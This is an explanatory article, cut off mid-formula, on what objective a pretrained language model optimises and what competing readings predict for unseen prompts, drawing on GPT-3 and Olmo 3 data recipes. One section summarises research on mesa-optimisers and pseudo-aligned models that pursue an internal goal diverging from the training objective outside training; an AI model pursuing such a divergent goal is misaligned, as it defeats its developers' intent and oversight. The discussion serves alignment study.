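# What objective a pretrained language model optimises, and what each way of stating it predicts for unseen prompts

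## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each thing that could come next. The large models behind today's chatbots start out as base models, which are neural networks that a developer has fitted to an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, but has not yet trained to act as assistants. This fitting is called pretraining. Its objective is to predict what comes next in a text, where "a text" can mean any text, the kind of text that people put on the web, or text from the particular collection that the developer used. These three readings are equivalent on the training data but differ for prompts that the data did not contain, which include most prompts longer than a sentence or so.

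### One token at a time

Models read text as tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. A common word such as "food" is one token, while a rare surname may be split into four. The tokens a model receives before it predicts are called the prompt, or prefix (technical papers usually say "context"). For any prefix, the model gives each entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. In an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020), the prefix is "The food was", and a model could give high probabilities to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland".

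Predictions of single tokens are enough to fix the probability of a whole text. Write t₁, t₂, …, tₙ for the tokens of the text in order. Then

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose that "The" opens a text with probability 0.1, that "food" follows it with probability 0.001, that "was" comes next with probability 0.2 and "bland" after that with probability 0.02. The chance that a text opens with "The food was bland" is then the product of the four, or four in ten million. The rule is an identity of probability theory and assumes nothing about language, so a model with every next-token probability right would also have the right probability for every sentence, letter and encyclopedia article. Generating text uses the same predictions. The program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prefix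 and asks for the next.

The base model in the dispute described below is GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes the usual practice of the time as pretraining on a large corpus followed by fine-tuning, a second, smaller round of training on one specific task. It objects that fine-tuning needs a new dataset for each task. A base model can do some tasks without fine-tuning if the user words the task as a piece of text to continue. To find out whether a film review is favourable, a user can paste in the review, add "The sentiment of this review is" and see whether "positive" or "negative" gets the higher probability. That exact prompt will rarely occur in the training data, so what a model does with unseen prompts matters a good deal in practice.

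### The loss

To train a network, developers need a score that says how badly it is predicting. For language models the score is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

L = −(1/n) × Σ log q(zᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of positions in the training data, xᵢ is the prefix at position i, zᵢ is the token that followed it there, and q is the model's probability. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. The loss at a position is 0 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, 0.693 nats if it gave 0.5, about 4.6 nats if it gave 0.01, and infinite if it gave 0. Training changes the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, in many small steps that lower L.

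*When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) treats next-token prediction as classification, with each token in the vocabulary as a class, and notes that cross-entropy loss does not account for how near outcomes are to each other. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the review continues with "delicious" and two models gave that word the same probability. They receive the same loss even if one spread its remaining probability over "tasty" and "lovely" and the other over "carburettor" and "seventeen".

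Many short prefixes occur more than once, and it helps to collect their occurrences. Both *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) and *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) rewrite the loss this way. For each distinct prefix x, let π(x) be the share of all positions at which it occurs, and let p(z | x) be the share of those occurrences at which the token z came next. The numbers p(z | x) make up the empirical next-token distribution for x. The loss becomes a weighted sum over the distinct prefixes in the data:

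L = Σ π(x) × [ H(x) + KL(x) ]

H(x) = −Σ p(z | x) log p(z | x)

KL(x) = Σ p(z | x) log [ p(z | x) / q(z | x) ]

H is the entropy, a measure of how varied the continuations of that prefix are, and it depends only on the data. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the model's extra loss. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the empirical ones. Adding the two lines confirms the split, because the terms in log p cancel and leave −Σ p log q, the average loss at that prefix. Training can therefore reduce only the KL terms. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) derives the same split for whole strings, where the loss of a model Q on text from a source P equals the entropy of P plus the KL divergence between P and Q.

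The prediction that minimises the training loss for a prefix is the table of how often each token followed it in the training data. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves this as a lemma and calls the optimal predictor a histogram of the next outcomes. Most entries in the table are zero, and *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives two reasons: the finite sample misses some valid continuations, and some tokens are not valid continuations at all. The training loss does not distinguish between these cases, so a valid word that never followed "The food was" in the training data gets the same zero as a stray bracket.

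Theorists therefore often work with the expected loss, which averages over the distribution the data came from instead of over the positions in a finite dataset. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* uses this loss, which is minimised by the true probability of each next word in the corpus distribution, not the observed frequency. According to the paper, a real network won't reach that optimum because training is imperfect, data are limited and the network can't express every function. The expected loss is closer than the training loss to what people want from a model, but unlike the training loss, it requires someone to specify which distribution is meant.

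### A prefix that occurs four times

Take a prefix that occurs four times in the data. Three times the next token is "a" and once it is "b". A model that gives "a" the probability q and "b" the rest has an average loss at this prefix of

−0.75 log q − 0.25 log (1 − q)

and setting the derivative to zero gives q = 0.75. Other choices cost more.

| Probability of "a" | Probability of "b" | Average loss (nats) | Part due to KL divergence |
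|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.562 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.655 | 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.131 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The 0.562 nats in the top row are entirely entropy. A model can't avoid this loss, because the same prefix had two different continuations and the prefix doesn't indicate which one comes next. A model that assigns all its probability to "a" is right three times out of four, but its loss on the fourth is infinite.

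Now suppose that "b" follows this prefix one time in ten in the language at large, and that its one appearance in four in the dataset was luck. The 0.75/0.25 prediction, which was best for the dataset, has an expected loss of 0.398 nats on the language, whereas a prediction of 0.9/0.1 would have an expected loss of 0.325. The model is the same in both calculations, and only the text it is supposed to predict has changed. The best predictions for the dataset and for the language differ fairly little at this prefix, because the data contain some evidence about what follows it.

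The training data contain no direct evidence about a prefix that never occurs in them. Its share π(x) is zero, so it adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model predicts there. The lemma in *LLM Biases* explicitly assumes that every prefix has a count above zero, which is necessary because the frequency would otherwise be zero divided by zero. Two models that give identical predictions on every prefix in the data have the same training loss, even if one continues an unseen prefix in sensible English and the other continues it with "b" every time.

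A network still returns probabilities for the unseen prefix, because it applies the weights it learned from familiar prefixes to every input. Those probabilities depend on the network's inductive bias, which is the tendency of its architecture and training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In practice, developers rely heavily on this bias. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion different runs of three tokens, so a corpus of ten trillion tokens could contain at most about 8 percent of them. Most of the missing runs are nonsense, but the number of possible prefixes multiplies by 50,000 with each further token, and by the length of a paragraph nearly all the sensible ones are missing too.

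### Why an objective has to reach beyond the data

In late 2021, AI forecasting researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked on the online forum LessWrong what the base objective of GPT-3 is. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "base objective" for the criterion a training process uses to select among possible models. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, the base objective is generally the expected return, which is the total reward the program collects on average.

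Hubinger and colleagues wanted the term to describe a way training can go wrong. They separate what a system is optimised for from what the system itself optimises. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. A neural network might search over possible outputs and pick those that score well by a standard represented inside it. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal standard a mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, whereas the mesa-objective emerges from training and can be any standard that led to good results there. A mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not robustly elsewhere.

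Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to find its way through mazes. The base objective gives it 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze the doors are red, so a program that heads for doors and a program that heads for red things do equally well. The program is then put in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. A program that still goes to the doors is robustly aligned, while one that still navigates well but goes to the red objects is pseudo-aligned. Hubinger and colleagues connect this with a known difficulty in reward learning, where a sample of an objective's outputs on some training data may not be enough to determine the objective.

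The verdict on the second program depends on the rule "1 for a door" covering blue doors, which it does even if there were none in training. The cross-entropy loss, by contrast, is calculated from the token that came next, and a prompt outside the data has no such token. The loss on that prompt is undefined until somebody supplies a next token or a distribution over next tokens. Kokotajlo was trying to picture what this type of alignment failure would look like in GPT-3. The model would have to do significantly worse in some use than in training, as measured by the base objective, so the base objective has to apply to that use.

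He granted that GPT-3 would also have to be a mesa-optimiser, and it's uncertain whether it is one. But the difficulty about the standard doesn't depend on that. Whatever goes on inside the network, anyone who says a base model did badly on a new prompt has some idea of what doing well would have been.

Kokotajlo offered four wordings of the objective. D is the dataset that OpenAI assembled for GPT-3, and the weights set how heavily training draws on each part.

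| Reading | The model is to predict the next word … |
|---|---|
| Plain prediction | … of whatever it is reading |
| Typical text | … supposing that it is reading typical internet text of 2019 |
| Weighted dataset | … supposing that it is reading a random sample, with stated weights, from D |
| Weighted dataset, seen text only | … supposing that it is reading a random sample from D′, which is D without the text that the model happened not to see, reweighted to match what it did see |

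He thought the weighted-dataset wording was in some sense the best, because it comes closest to what OpenAI did. But he saw that the same reasoning supports D′, since an objective that matches the actual training should exclude text that never reached the model. It also bothered him that both dataset wordings leave undefined how well GPT-3 does on a prompt outside the dataset, which means it can't do badly there. Pseudo-alignment is then impossible by definition, regardless of how the model behaves. The plain-prediction and typical-text wordings avoid this problem, but they describe something broader than the procedure OpenAI ran.

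He had a similar doubt about reinforcement learning. "Expected return" might mean the return in one particular environment or in any, and a program arguably has no expected return once its training has stopped. The replies ranged from outright endorsement of the weighted dataset to the suggestion that he was asking the wrong question.

### Three prompts

The wordings are easier to compare on specific cases. Three are enough, each absent from the training data for a different reason.

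Prompt A is the start of an ordinary sentence that nobody has written before, such as "The plumber left his second-best ladder in the choir loft, and by Thursday". It is missing from the training data only by chance. The data often mention plumbers and ladders and contain many sentences with this structure, and another scrape of the web could have included this one. Any fluent reader of English can tell a good continuation from a poor one.

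Prompt B is the heading of a mathematics paper dated 2050, with a title, an author, a university and the line "Received 3 March 2050". If the developer collected the data in 2019, it could not include a real paper from 2050, however large the dataset was. It could include other text with that date, because a novelist may have invented such a paper or an editor may have mistyped 2005 as 2050. A good continuation could therefore be either of two very different texts, the mathematics of 2050 or what somebody in 2019 would write under such a heading.

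Prompt C is a string of twenty tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 entries gives about 10⁹⁴ such strings, so any given one is almost certain to be missing from the training data. The web contains some gibberish, such as corrupted files and passwords, and some of it looks much like C. But C has no author or subject, and it is hard to say what a correct continuation would be, apart from more gibberish.

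## First answer: a weighted sample of the dataset

The weighted-dataset reading has the firmest basis in fact of the three, although it works worst on prompts like A, B and C. A base objective is the criterion training selects by, and training could select only on text it processed. Every adjustment to GPT-3 came from its loss on passages OpenAI had collected, and OpenAI's sampling rule determined how often each kind of passage came up. Anyone with the data and the rule can work out the criterion without deciding what is typical of the web or what makes a continuation good.

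In Kokotajlo's LessWrong thread *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective*, one commenter chose the third of four wordings, a random sample from dataset D with stated weights, and called it "the correct answer".

### GPT-3's recipe

Brown and colleagues published enough about GPT-3's data to fill in the third wording almost completely. They began with 41 monthly instalments, from 2016 to 2019, of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering cut these from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They then added WebText2 (web pages gathered by following links), two collections of books from the internet, and the English Wikipedia. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens from this mixture. The sampling weights below are the shares of training drawn from each source and are unrelated to the network's weights.

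| Source | Tokens available | Share by size | Sampling weight | Passes over the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

Training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl data, so an average Wikipedia passage came up nearly eight times as often as an average Common Crawl passage. Brown and colleagues deliberately sampled more often from the sources they considered better. The published numbers are slightly inconsistent (22 percent of 300 billion tokens would be about 3.5 passes over WebText2, but the reported figure is 2.9), though the discrepancy is too small to matter here.

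The filter applied a second set of weights inside Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to tell curated text, such as WebText and Wikipedia, from raw crawled pages, and used it to give each crawled document a score between 0 and 1. According to an appendix to their paper, they then drew a random number for each document from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9 and kept the document if the number was greater than 1 minus its score. With the software function they used, a document with score s was kept with probability (2 − s)⁻⁹, which is 100 percent for a score of 1, 42 percent for 0.9, 2.6 percent for 0.5 and 0.2 percent for 0. The rule kept a few low-scoring documents because they wanted to include some that were unlike the curated text.

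They also removed near-duplicates within each source, which shrank the data by 10 percent on average, and removed pages from Common Crawl that were already in WebText.

### What weights do to a prediction

All these choices affect the model through one formula. Let p be the distribution of the raw text, and let w be the weight of a document, meaning how heavily training draws on it. Pick a position in the raw text at random, and call the prefix there x and the next token z. Weighting multiplies each occurrence of x followed by z by the weight of the document that contains it. The weighted text therefore has the distribution

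q(x, z) = p(x, z) × E[w | x, z] / E[w]

where E[w | x, z] is the average weight over the places where z follows x. Dividing by E[w], the average over all the text, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Summing over every possible next token gives the frequency of the prefix alone:

q(x) = p(x) × E[w | x] / E[w]

Dividing the first line by the second gives the prediction with the lowest expected loss on the weighted text:

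q(z | x) = p(z | x) × E[w | x, z] / E[w | x]

Weighting makes a token more probable if the documents where it follows the prefix have higher weights, on average, than all the documents containing the prefix. Doubling every weight changes nothing because the overall average cancels. The weights matter only if documents with different weights contain the prefix and tend to continue it differently.

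Filtering is a case of the same formula. Let w be the probability that the filter accepts a document. Then E[w | x, z] is the probability of acceptance given the prefix and the next token, E[w | x] is the probability of acceptance given the prefix alone, and Bayes' rule turns the right-hand side into

q(z | x) = p(z | x, accepted)

The best prediction for the filtered text is thus the best prediction for the raw text, given that the document passed the filter. GPT-3's rule fits this form, with w = (2 − s)⁻⁹. Removing exact duplicates fits too, because it amounts to giving each of k identical copies a weight of 1/k.

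Some preparation steps edit documents, which no choice of document weights can reproduce. For example, to keep test questions out of the data, Brown and colleagues searched for runs of 13 words that also occurred in their benchmarks. They cut out each run with 200 characters on either side and kept the remaining pieces. Reweighting also can't give a positive probability to a continuation that has zero probability in the raw text.

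### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that raw text is 10 percent encyclopedia and 90 percent forum, and that the prefix "The capital of Australia is" is equally common in both. The encyclopedia continues it with "Canberra" with probability 0.98, and the forum, where plenty of people think it is Sydney, with probability 0.70. In the raw text "Canberra" has the probability

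0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.728

If the encyclopedia now gets nine times the weight of the forum, the average weight at this prefix is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. Where "Canberra" comes next, the average is (0.098 × 9 + 0.63 × 1) / 0.728, or about 2.08. By the formula, the new probability is 0.728 × 2.08 / 1.8 = 0.84. This is halfway between the encyclopedia's 0.98 and the forum's 0.70 because the weighting makes the two sources equally common at this prefix.

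A classifier can produce the same result without anyone setting a weight. If it accepts 90 percent of encyclopedia text and 10 percent of forum text, then half of what it accepts comes from the encyclopedia, and "Canberra" again gets 0.84.

The effect is much smaller if the prompt's style indicates its source. Suppose the sentence follows a pronunciation guide and a bracketed founding date, a style 100 times as likely in the encyclopedia as on the forum. Before any weighting, the odds that the text is from the encyclopedia are then 10 to 0.9 instead of 0.1 to 0.9. The table also includes a prompt in a style 100 times as likely on the forum as in the encyclopedia.

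| Style of the prompt | "Canberra", raw text | "Canberra", encyclopedia weighted ninefold |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in both | 0.728 | 0.840 |
| 100 times likelier in the encyclopedia | 0.957 | 0.977 |
| 100 times likelier on the forum | 0.700 | 0.703 |

A ninefold weighting is close to the ratio of nearly eight between Wikipedia and Common Crawl in GPT-3's training. If real sources behaved like the two in this example, OpenAI's choice of weights would have mattered a lot for short, bare prompts and little for prompts with a recognisable style.

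This arithmetic treats p as a distribution over text that people might write. If p is instead the table of counts from a finite dataset, the weights have much less effect. A prefix of several dozen words usually occurs in only one document, so E[w | x, z] and E[w | x] are equal and the weights cancel. The model with the lowest loss at that prefix then assigns probability 1 to whatever came next in that document, whether the document was an encyclopedia article or spam. A model that perfectly met the third wording, taken literally, would therefore reproduce memorised text from D on long prefixes.

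Brown and colleagues clearly did not want that. They describe repeating their better sources as accepting a small amount of overfitting in exchange for higher-quality data. Overfitting means fitting the training data at the expense of other text, which is a drawback only if you want the model to predict other text too. The commenter could fairly reply that the base objective is what training selects for, which is different from what developers want. But then the weighted-dataset reading describes the training procedure and leaves open what the procedure was for.

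### A dataset that changes during training

GPT-3 used one data mixture throughout training, but more recent models often don't. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an example in unusual detail. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data and code along with the models. The base models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, or network weights.

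The web portion of Olmo 3's training data began as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Filters for spam, adult sites, odd lengths, excess symbols, internal repetition and languages other than English removed 84.6 percent of them. Two-thirds of the rest were exact copies of other documents, and further deduplication left 9.7 billion. Ettinger and colleagues then used classifiers to sort these into 480 groups, by 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and set a repetition rate for each group. In the example they plot, training skips the bottom 40 percent of a topic by quality and repeats the top 5 percent seven times. The quality classifier's examples of good text came from sets of instructions and answers, a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and conversations with chatbots. A document therefore gets a high weight for resembling a helpful answer, whereas GPT-3's filter favoured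 documents that resembled WebText and Wikipedia.

Training had three stages. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" used another 100 billion, and a final stage of 50 or 100 billion adapted the models to long documents. The sources changed a lot between the first two stages.

| Kind of text | Share of pretraining | Share of midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| General and science web pages | 76.1% | 27.4% |
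| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Code from GitHub | 6.9% | 10.0% |
| Mathematics web pages and papers in LaTeX | 3.4% | none as a separate source |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | none as a separate source |
| Sources labelled synthetic | none | 57.5% |

It isn't obvious which weights to use in "a random sample, with stated weights, from D". The natural choice is to pool all the training stages, but midtraining would then be less than 2 percent of the total and would hardly affect the weights, even though it affected the models far more. Ettinger and colleagues tested two midtraining mixes of 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on the mix without mathematics, code and reasoning scored 27.5 on their mathematics tests and 0.1 on tests of filling gaps in code. The model trained on the mix without question-answering and instruction data scored 60.8 and 37.7. The pooled weights over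 the whole of training would be almost the same for both models, so the order of the data matters, and a single list of weights leaves it out.

A defender of the reading can say that the objective changed whenever the data did, so Olmo 3 had one base objective for pretraining, another for midtraining and a third for long documents. This is accurate, but it doesn't settle which of the three applies to the finished model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues also ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the resulting models, so the last stage started from a network that neither run had reached by lowering its loss.

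Much of the synthetic text has no source in the ordinary sense, but the weighted-dataset reading still covers it, because text is in D if the developer put it there. To make one set of multiple-choice questions, Ettinger and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite discussions from academic parts of Reddit. For a mathematics set, they generated 100 new problems from each of 7,500 existing ones, with Python solutions and conversations about the solutions. The typical-text reading fits this stage badly, since hardly anything on the web resembles these files.

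They also rearranged some text that people had written. They split half of the midtraining code files into a beginning, a middle and an end, and trained the model to predict the middle from the other two parts. The model still predicts tokens one at a time, but not in the order they had in the original file.

The loss itself can also differ from a plain average over every token. Developers can mask some tokens, giving them a weight of zero, so that the model reads them but training ignores its predictions of them. If the choice of positions doesn't depend on the token that comes next, masking leaves the best prediction after a prefix unchanged as long as that prefix also occurs unmasked, but if every occurrence is masked, the loss no longer defines a best prediction there. Developers can also add terms to the loss. In multi-token prediction, the network predicts several upcoming tokens from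 the same prefix, and training lowers a weighted sum of the losses. A network with unlimited capacity could make each prediction optimal, so the extra terms wouldn't worsen its next-token probabilities. A real network uses many of the same weights for all the predictions, so it may lose a little accuracy on one to gain accuracy on another. GPT-3's training included a simpler addition called weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero to limit overfitting, so an exact statement of its objective would have to include that too.

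One experiment in *Olmo 3* shows why it is still worth stating exactly what the dataset contains. Ettinger and colleagues ran short training tests on instruction data that contained special markers for the turns of a chat. The models then produced the markers when they answered test questions. They scored 0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while models trained on the same data without markers scored 49.4. This was mostly because the markers prevented the answers from being read automatically. A version that spelled out the chat format in ordinary text scored 46.0. The markers had not appeared in pretraining and are not part of normal web writing, yet one small set of files was enough to make the models produce them in answers to other prompts.

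### No signal, no fact

Kokotajlo objects that the dataset wordings leave performance on unseen prompts undefined, and this objection would remain even if every developer used one fixed mixture and a plain loss. In *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective*, the commenter who defended the third wording accepted this and saw no problem with it. Training on a prompt gives a model a signal, and if GPT-3 never trained on the prompt, there is no fact about which signal it received. People can discuss the signal GPT-3 would have received if the prompt had been in the data, but in the commenter's view that question has no answer in the actual world.

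This seems right as a point about training signals. How well it answers the objection depends on what the counterfactual can provide, which varies with the prompt. Some text outside D already has a continuation. The Penn Treebank, a standard collection for testing language models, predates the modern web and is largely absent from GPT-3's training data. Brown and colleagues measured GPT-3's perplexity on it (the exponential of the average loss) and got 20.5, compared with 35.8 for the best earlier result without training on the collection. Measuring this did not require deciding what GPT-3's base objective was. The third wording allows the measurement, but it gives the Penn Treebank a weight of zero, so it provides no reason to call the lower perplexity better.

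A newly typed prompt has no continuation yet. To say what training signal it would have given, we have to imagine a document that contains it, and the signal depends on which document we imagine. If the document continues the plumber's sentence with the word "carburettor" forty times, then training on it would have rewarded that continuation. The counterfactual can serve as a standard only if there is a rule for which documents to imagine, and the weighted-dataset reading doesn't include one. The commenter's reply therefore defends the third wording as an account of how training selected GPT-3, but it gives Kokotajlo no way to describe a failure on a new prompt.

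The developers selected the weights in "a weighted sample from D", and they used text outside D to judge the selection. Brown and colleagues report that their quality filter lowered the loss on a range of text samples from outside the training distribution. Ettinger and colleagues built their method around this kind of check. They trained many small models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to a set of test questions. From the results they estimated which mixture would train a model to predict such answers best, subject to limits on how often any source could repeat. When they used questions weighted towards coding, the resulting mixture favoured coding.

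### Whether to count text the model never saw

Kokotajlo asked the commenter why the third wording was better than the fourth, which replaces D with D′. He suggested that the third gives the weights the developers intended, while the fourth describes what happened. The commenter thought the fourth confused the terms. When AI researchers refer to GPT-3's training data, they mean the text GPT-3 was actually trained on, not text OpenAI collected but didn't use. Kokotajlo replied that in that case he had probably chosen his words badly, and that his fourth wording seemed to be what the commenter meant by the third.

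So they more or less agreed on the fourth wording, but called it the third. The gap between D and D′ is large for GPT-3. OpenAI sampled each source without replacement until it had used the whole source once, so at 0.44 passes over Common Crawl, the model was not trained on 56 percent of the filtered crawl. Together with the unused part of Books2, the unused text comes to about 260 billion tokens, slightly more than half of the total in the table of sources.

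Ettinger and colleagues call all the prepared text that was available the "pool" (9.3 trillion tokens for pretraining) and the text actually used the "mix" (5.9 trillion). They released both. The bigger model processed about 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, slightly less than the full mix.

As Kokotajlo saw, D′ matches what happened more closely than D does. But it makes every test on fresh text irrelevant to the objective, including the one developers rely on most. To check for overfitting, Brown and colleagues held back a validation set, which is text from the same distribution as the training data but never used in training. Under D′, the model has no defined performance on that text. Under D, the text GPT-3 saw counts as one random draw from a larger collection, and the rest of the collection is a fair test. This makes D more useful, but it no longer describes only what happened. The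 same reasoning could be extended beyond D, because D was itself one draw from what a crawler might have collected in those years.

### The three prompts under this reading

Taken strictly, this reading does not rank any continuation above another for any of the three prompts, whether we use D or D′. For the plumber's sentence (prompt A), it gives "He had fallen off it" no higher rank than a string of brackets.

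A looser version takes that further step and is based on what OpenAI's recipe would produce if someone ran it again on a fresh crawl of the same years, with the same filter and weights. Prompt A then has a best prediction, which is the raw-text prediction adjusted by the formula. The sentence could come from a comic novel or a parish newsletter, and a mixture with more books would shift the prediction towards the novel.

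Prompt B, the mathematics paper dated 2050, can turn up in such a crawl only as fiction, a typing error or something similar, so this reading never predicts the mathematics of 2050. The weights affect which of these explanations is most likely. In a mixture with many novels, the heading is more likely to be a novelist's invention, but in one like Olmo 3's, with 13.6 percent academic PDFs, it is more likely to be a real paper from 2005 with a mistyped year, and the best continuation is an ordinary abstract.

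For the random string, prompt C, the result depends on the filter. GPT-3's rule keeps about one in 500 documents even among the lowest-scoring, so some corrupted files and lists of passwords would remain, and the best prediction would be whatever follows such strings in them. A filter with a hard cut-off might reject every document that could contain the string. E[w | x] would then be zero, and the formula would give zero divided by zero.

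## Second answer: text typical of the web

On the typical-text reading, the training data is a sample, and the model's objective is to predict the process that produced it, much as a pollster interviews a thousand voters to learn about the whole electorate. The objective therefore also covers text that a fresh crawl would collect. In Kokotajlo's wording, the model is to predict the next word supposing that it is reading typical internet text of 2019.

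Let P be the probability that the process gives to any stretch of text. The best prediction after a prompt x is then

P(z | x) = P(x followed by z) / P(x)

which exists whenever P(x) is above zero, whether or not x turned up in the sample. The word "supposing" also matters. A prompt that somebody types today is not internet text of 2019, but the reading has the model treat it as if it were. The best prediction is what would probably have followed those words on the web, and the user may have something quite different in mind.

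### The physics analogy

The best-known version of this idea is "Simulators", an essay published in September 2022 by the pseudonymous writer janus. Janus describes the objective of pretraining as conditional inference over the training distribution, meaning that the model should give each continuation the probability it has, given the prompt, in the distribution the data came from.

Janus compares a base model to the laws of physics. Someone who watches enough objects move can work out the laws of motion, which also apply to starting positions nobody has observed. Similarly, a network that has learned how text develops can continue prompts that never occurred in training, most of which combine familiar parts in new ways. Janus calls the model a simulator, and the characters and situations in its text simulacra. This distinction explains why a base model can write both sides of an argument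 without holding either view. It also explains why a false statement can be a good prediction, since the loss rewards realistic text and people often write false things.

Janus acknowledges two limits to the analogy and leaves them as questions for later. The training data are a limited sample, so several "laws" may fit them equally well but give different predictions for other text. The text of a prompt also leaves out most of the circumstances in which somebody wrote it.

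### A camera pointed at the world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) says more about the process that produces the text. It begins with an imagined AI that predicts what a camera in a vault will show. If a thief takes the diamond from the vault and puts a screen in front of the lens that makes the diamond appear to still be there, the right prediction is the same as if nobody had touched it. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole procedure that turns events into training data. People write about some of what happens, some of that writing reaches the internet, and the developer scrapes, filters and tokenises some of what is there. A good predictor needs some model of both the world and the camera.

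A prompt is therefore an observation rather than a fact about the world. Typing "New York Times" above an article gives the model evidence that these words appear on a page, which is much weaker than evidence that the article appeared on the newspaper's website. Hubinger and colleagues describe prompting as "back inference", in which the model infers the states of the world that most likely produced the words and uses them to predict the words that come next.

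The result depends on what the model has learned. In one of their examples, the prompt contains a report that Evan Hubinger is moving out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that has learned little about him might infer that he wants to go home to his family. One that has learned that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there has been an earthquake.

### Averaging over sources

Both accounts rely on the same piece of probability theory. Write s for a source, such as a newspaper, a forum or a particular author. Then

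P(z | x) = Σ P(s | x) × P(z | s, x)

P(s | x) = P(s) × P(x | s) / P(x)

The second line is Bayes' rule. A source is probable, given the prompt, if it is common to begin with and often produces text like the prompt. The first line then averages the sources' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. The example about the capital of Australia used the same calculation.

Ryan Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, considers a news item that begins "NEW YORK—After John McCain was seen bartending at a seedy nightclub". From a few quick samples, he estimated that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 gave about a 90 percent chance that this came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Even a model that put this chance at 100 percent would still spread its probability over the paper's possible writers and publication dates. Its next-token probabilities would average over these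 possibilities, so they needn't match what any one writer would write.

### The paper dated 2050

The following numbers for prompt B are invented. Suppose that of all documents with this kind of heading, whatever their year, 30 percent are journal papers, 2 percent are pages by cranks and 0.1 percent are fiction. The rest are things like technical reports, which in this example never carry the year 2050. Journals print that year by mistake in one paper in a million. Cranks use it on one page in ten thousand, and fiction writers use it in one document in twenty.

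| Source | Share before seeing the year | Chance of the year 2050 | Product | Share after seeing the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | 0.3 | 0.000001 | 0.0000003 | 0.6% |
| Crank page | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.000002 | 3.8% |
| Fiction | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 95.6% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the three. Journals are 300 times as common as fiction, but fiction is 50,000 times as likely to carry the date, so fiction is about 167 times as probable given the date. A model that met the typical-text objective would therefore continue the heading as fiction. It wouldn't work out the mathematics of 2050, however good it was at mathematics, because no document in the population contains mathematics from 2050.

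The answer is sensitive to the rate of misprints. If journals printed 2050 by mistake once in 6,000 papers, a misdated real paper would be about as likely as fiction. A longer prompt can also change the answer. Suppose the prompt continues with two pages of competent, original mathematics, found in 90 percent of the journal papers but only one in a thousand of the stories and crank pages. The shares become 84 percent journal, 16 percent fiction and under 1 percent crank. The model should then continue the text as an ordinary paper whose author mistyped the year.

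### Examples in a prompt as evidence

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked out a version of this theory in which the sources are exact mathematical objects. They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, even though such lists are unusual text. In a biography, "German" might be followed by "physicist", but hardly ever by "Mahatma Gandhi".

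Their theory uses hidden Markov models, which produce a sequence by moving among states that the reader can't see. At each step the current state emits a token, and a table of transition probabilities determines how likely each state is to come next. Xie and colleagues call whatever fixes this table a concept. The process draws one concept at random for each document and uses it throughout. One concept might produce biographies that go from name to nationality to occupation. Predicting the next token well means inferring the concept from the tokens so far, so the concept corresponds to the source s in the formula.

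A prompt consists of n examples, all produced under the same concept θ*, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. For any other concept θ, let

r = (1/n) × log [ P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*) ]

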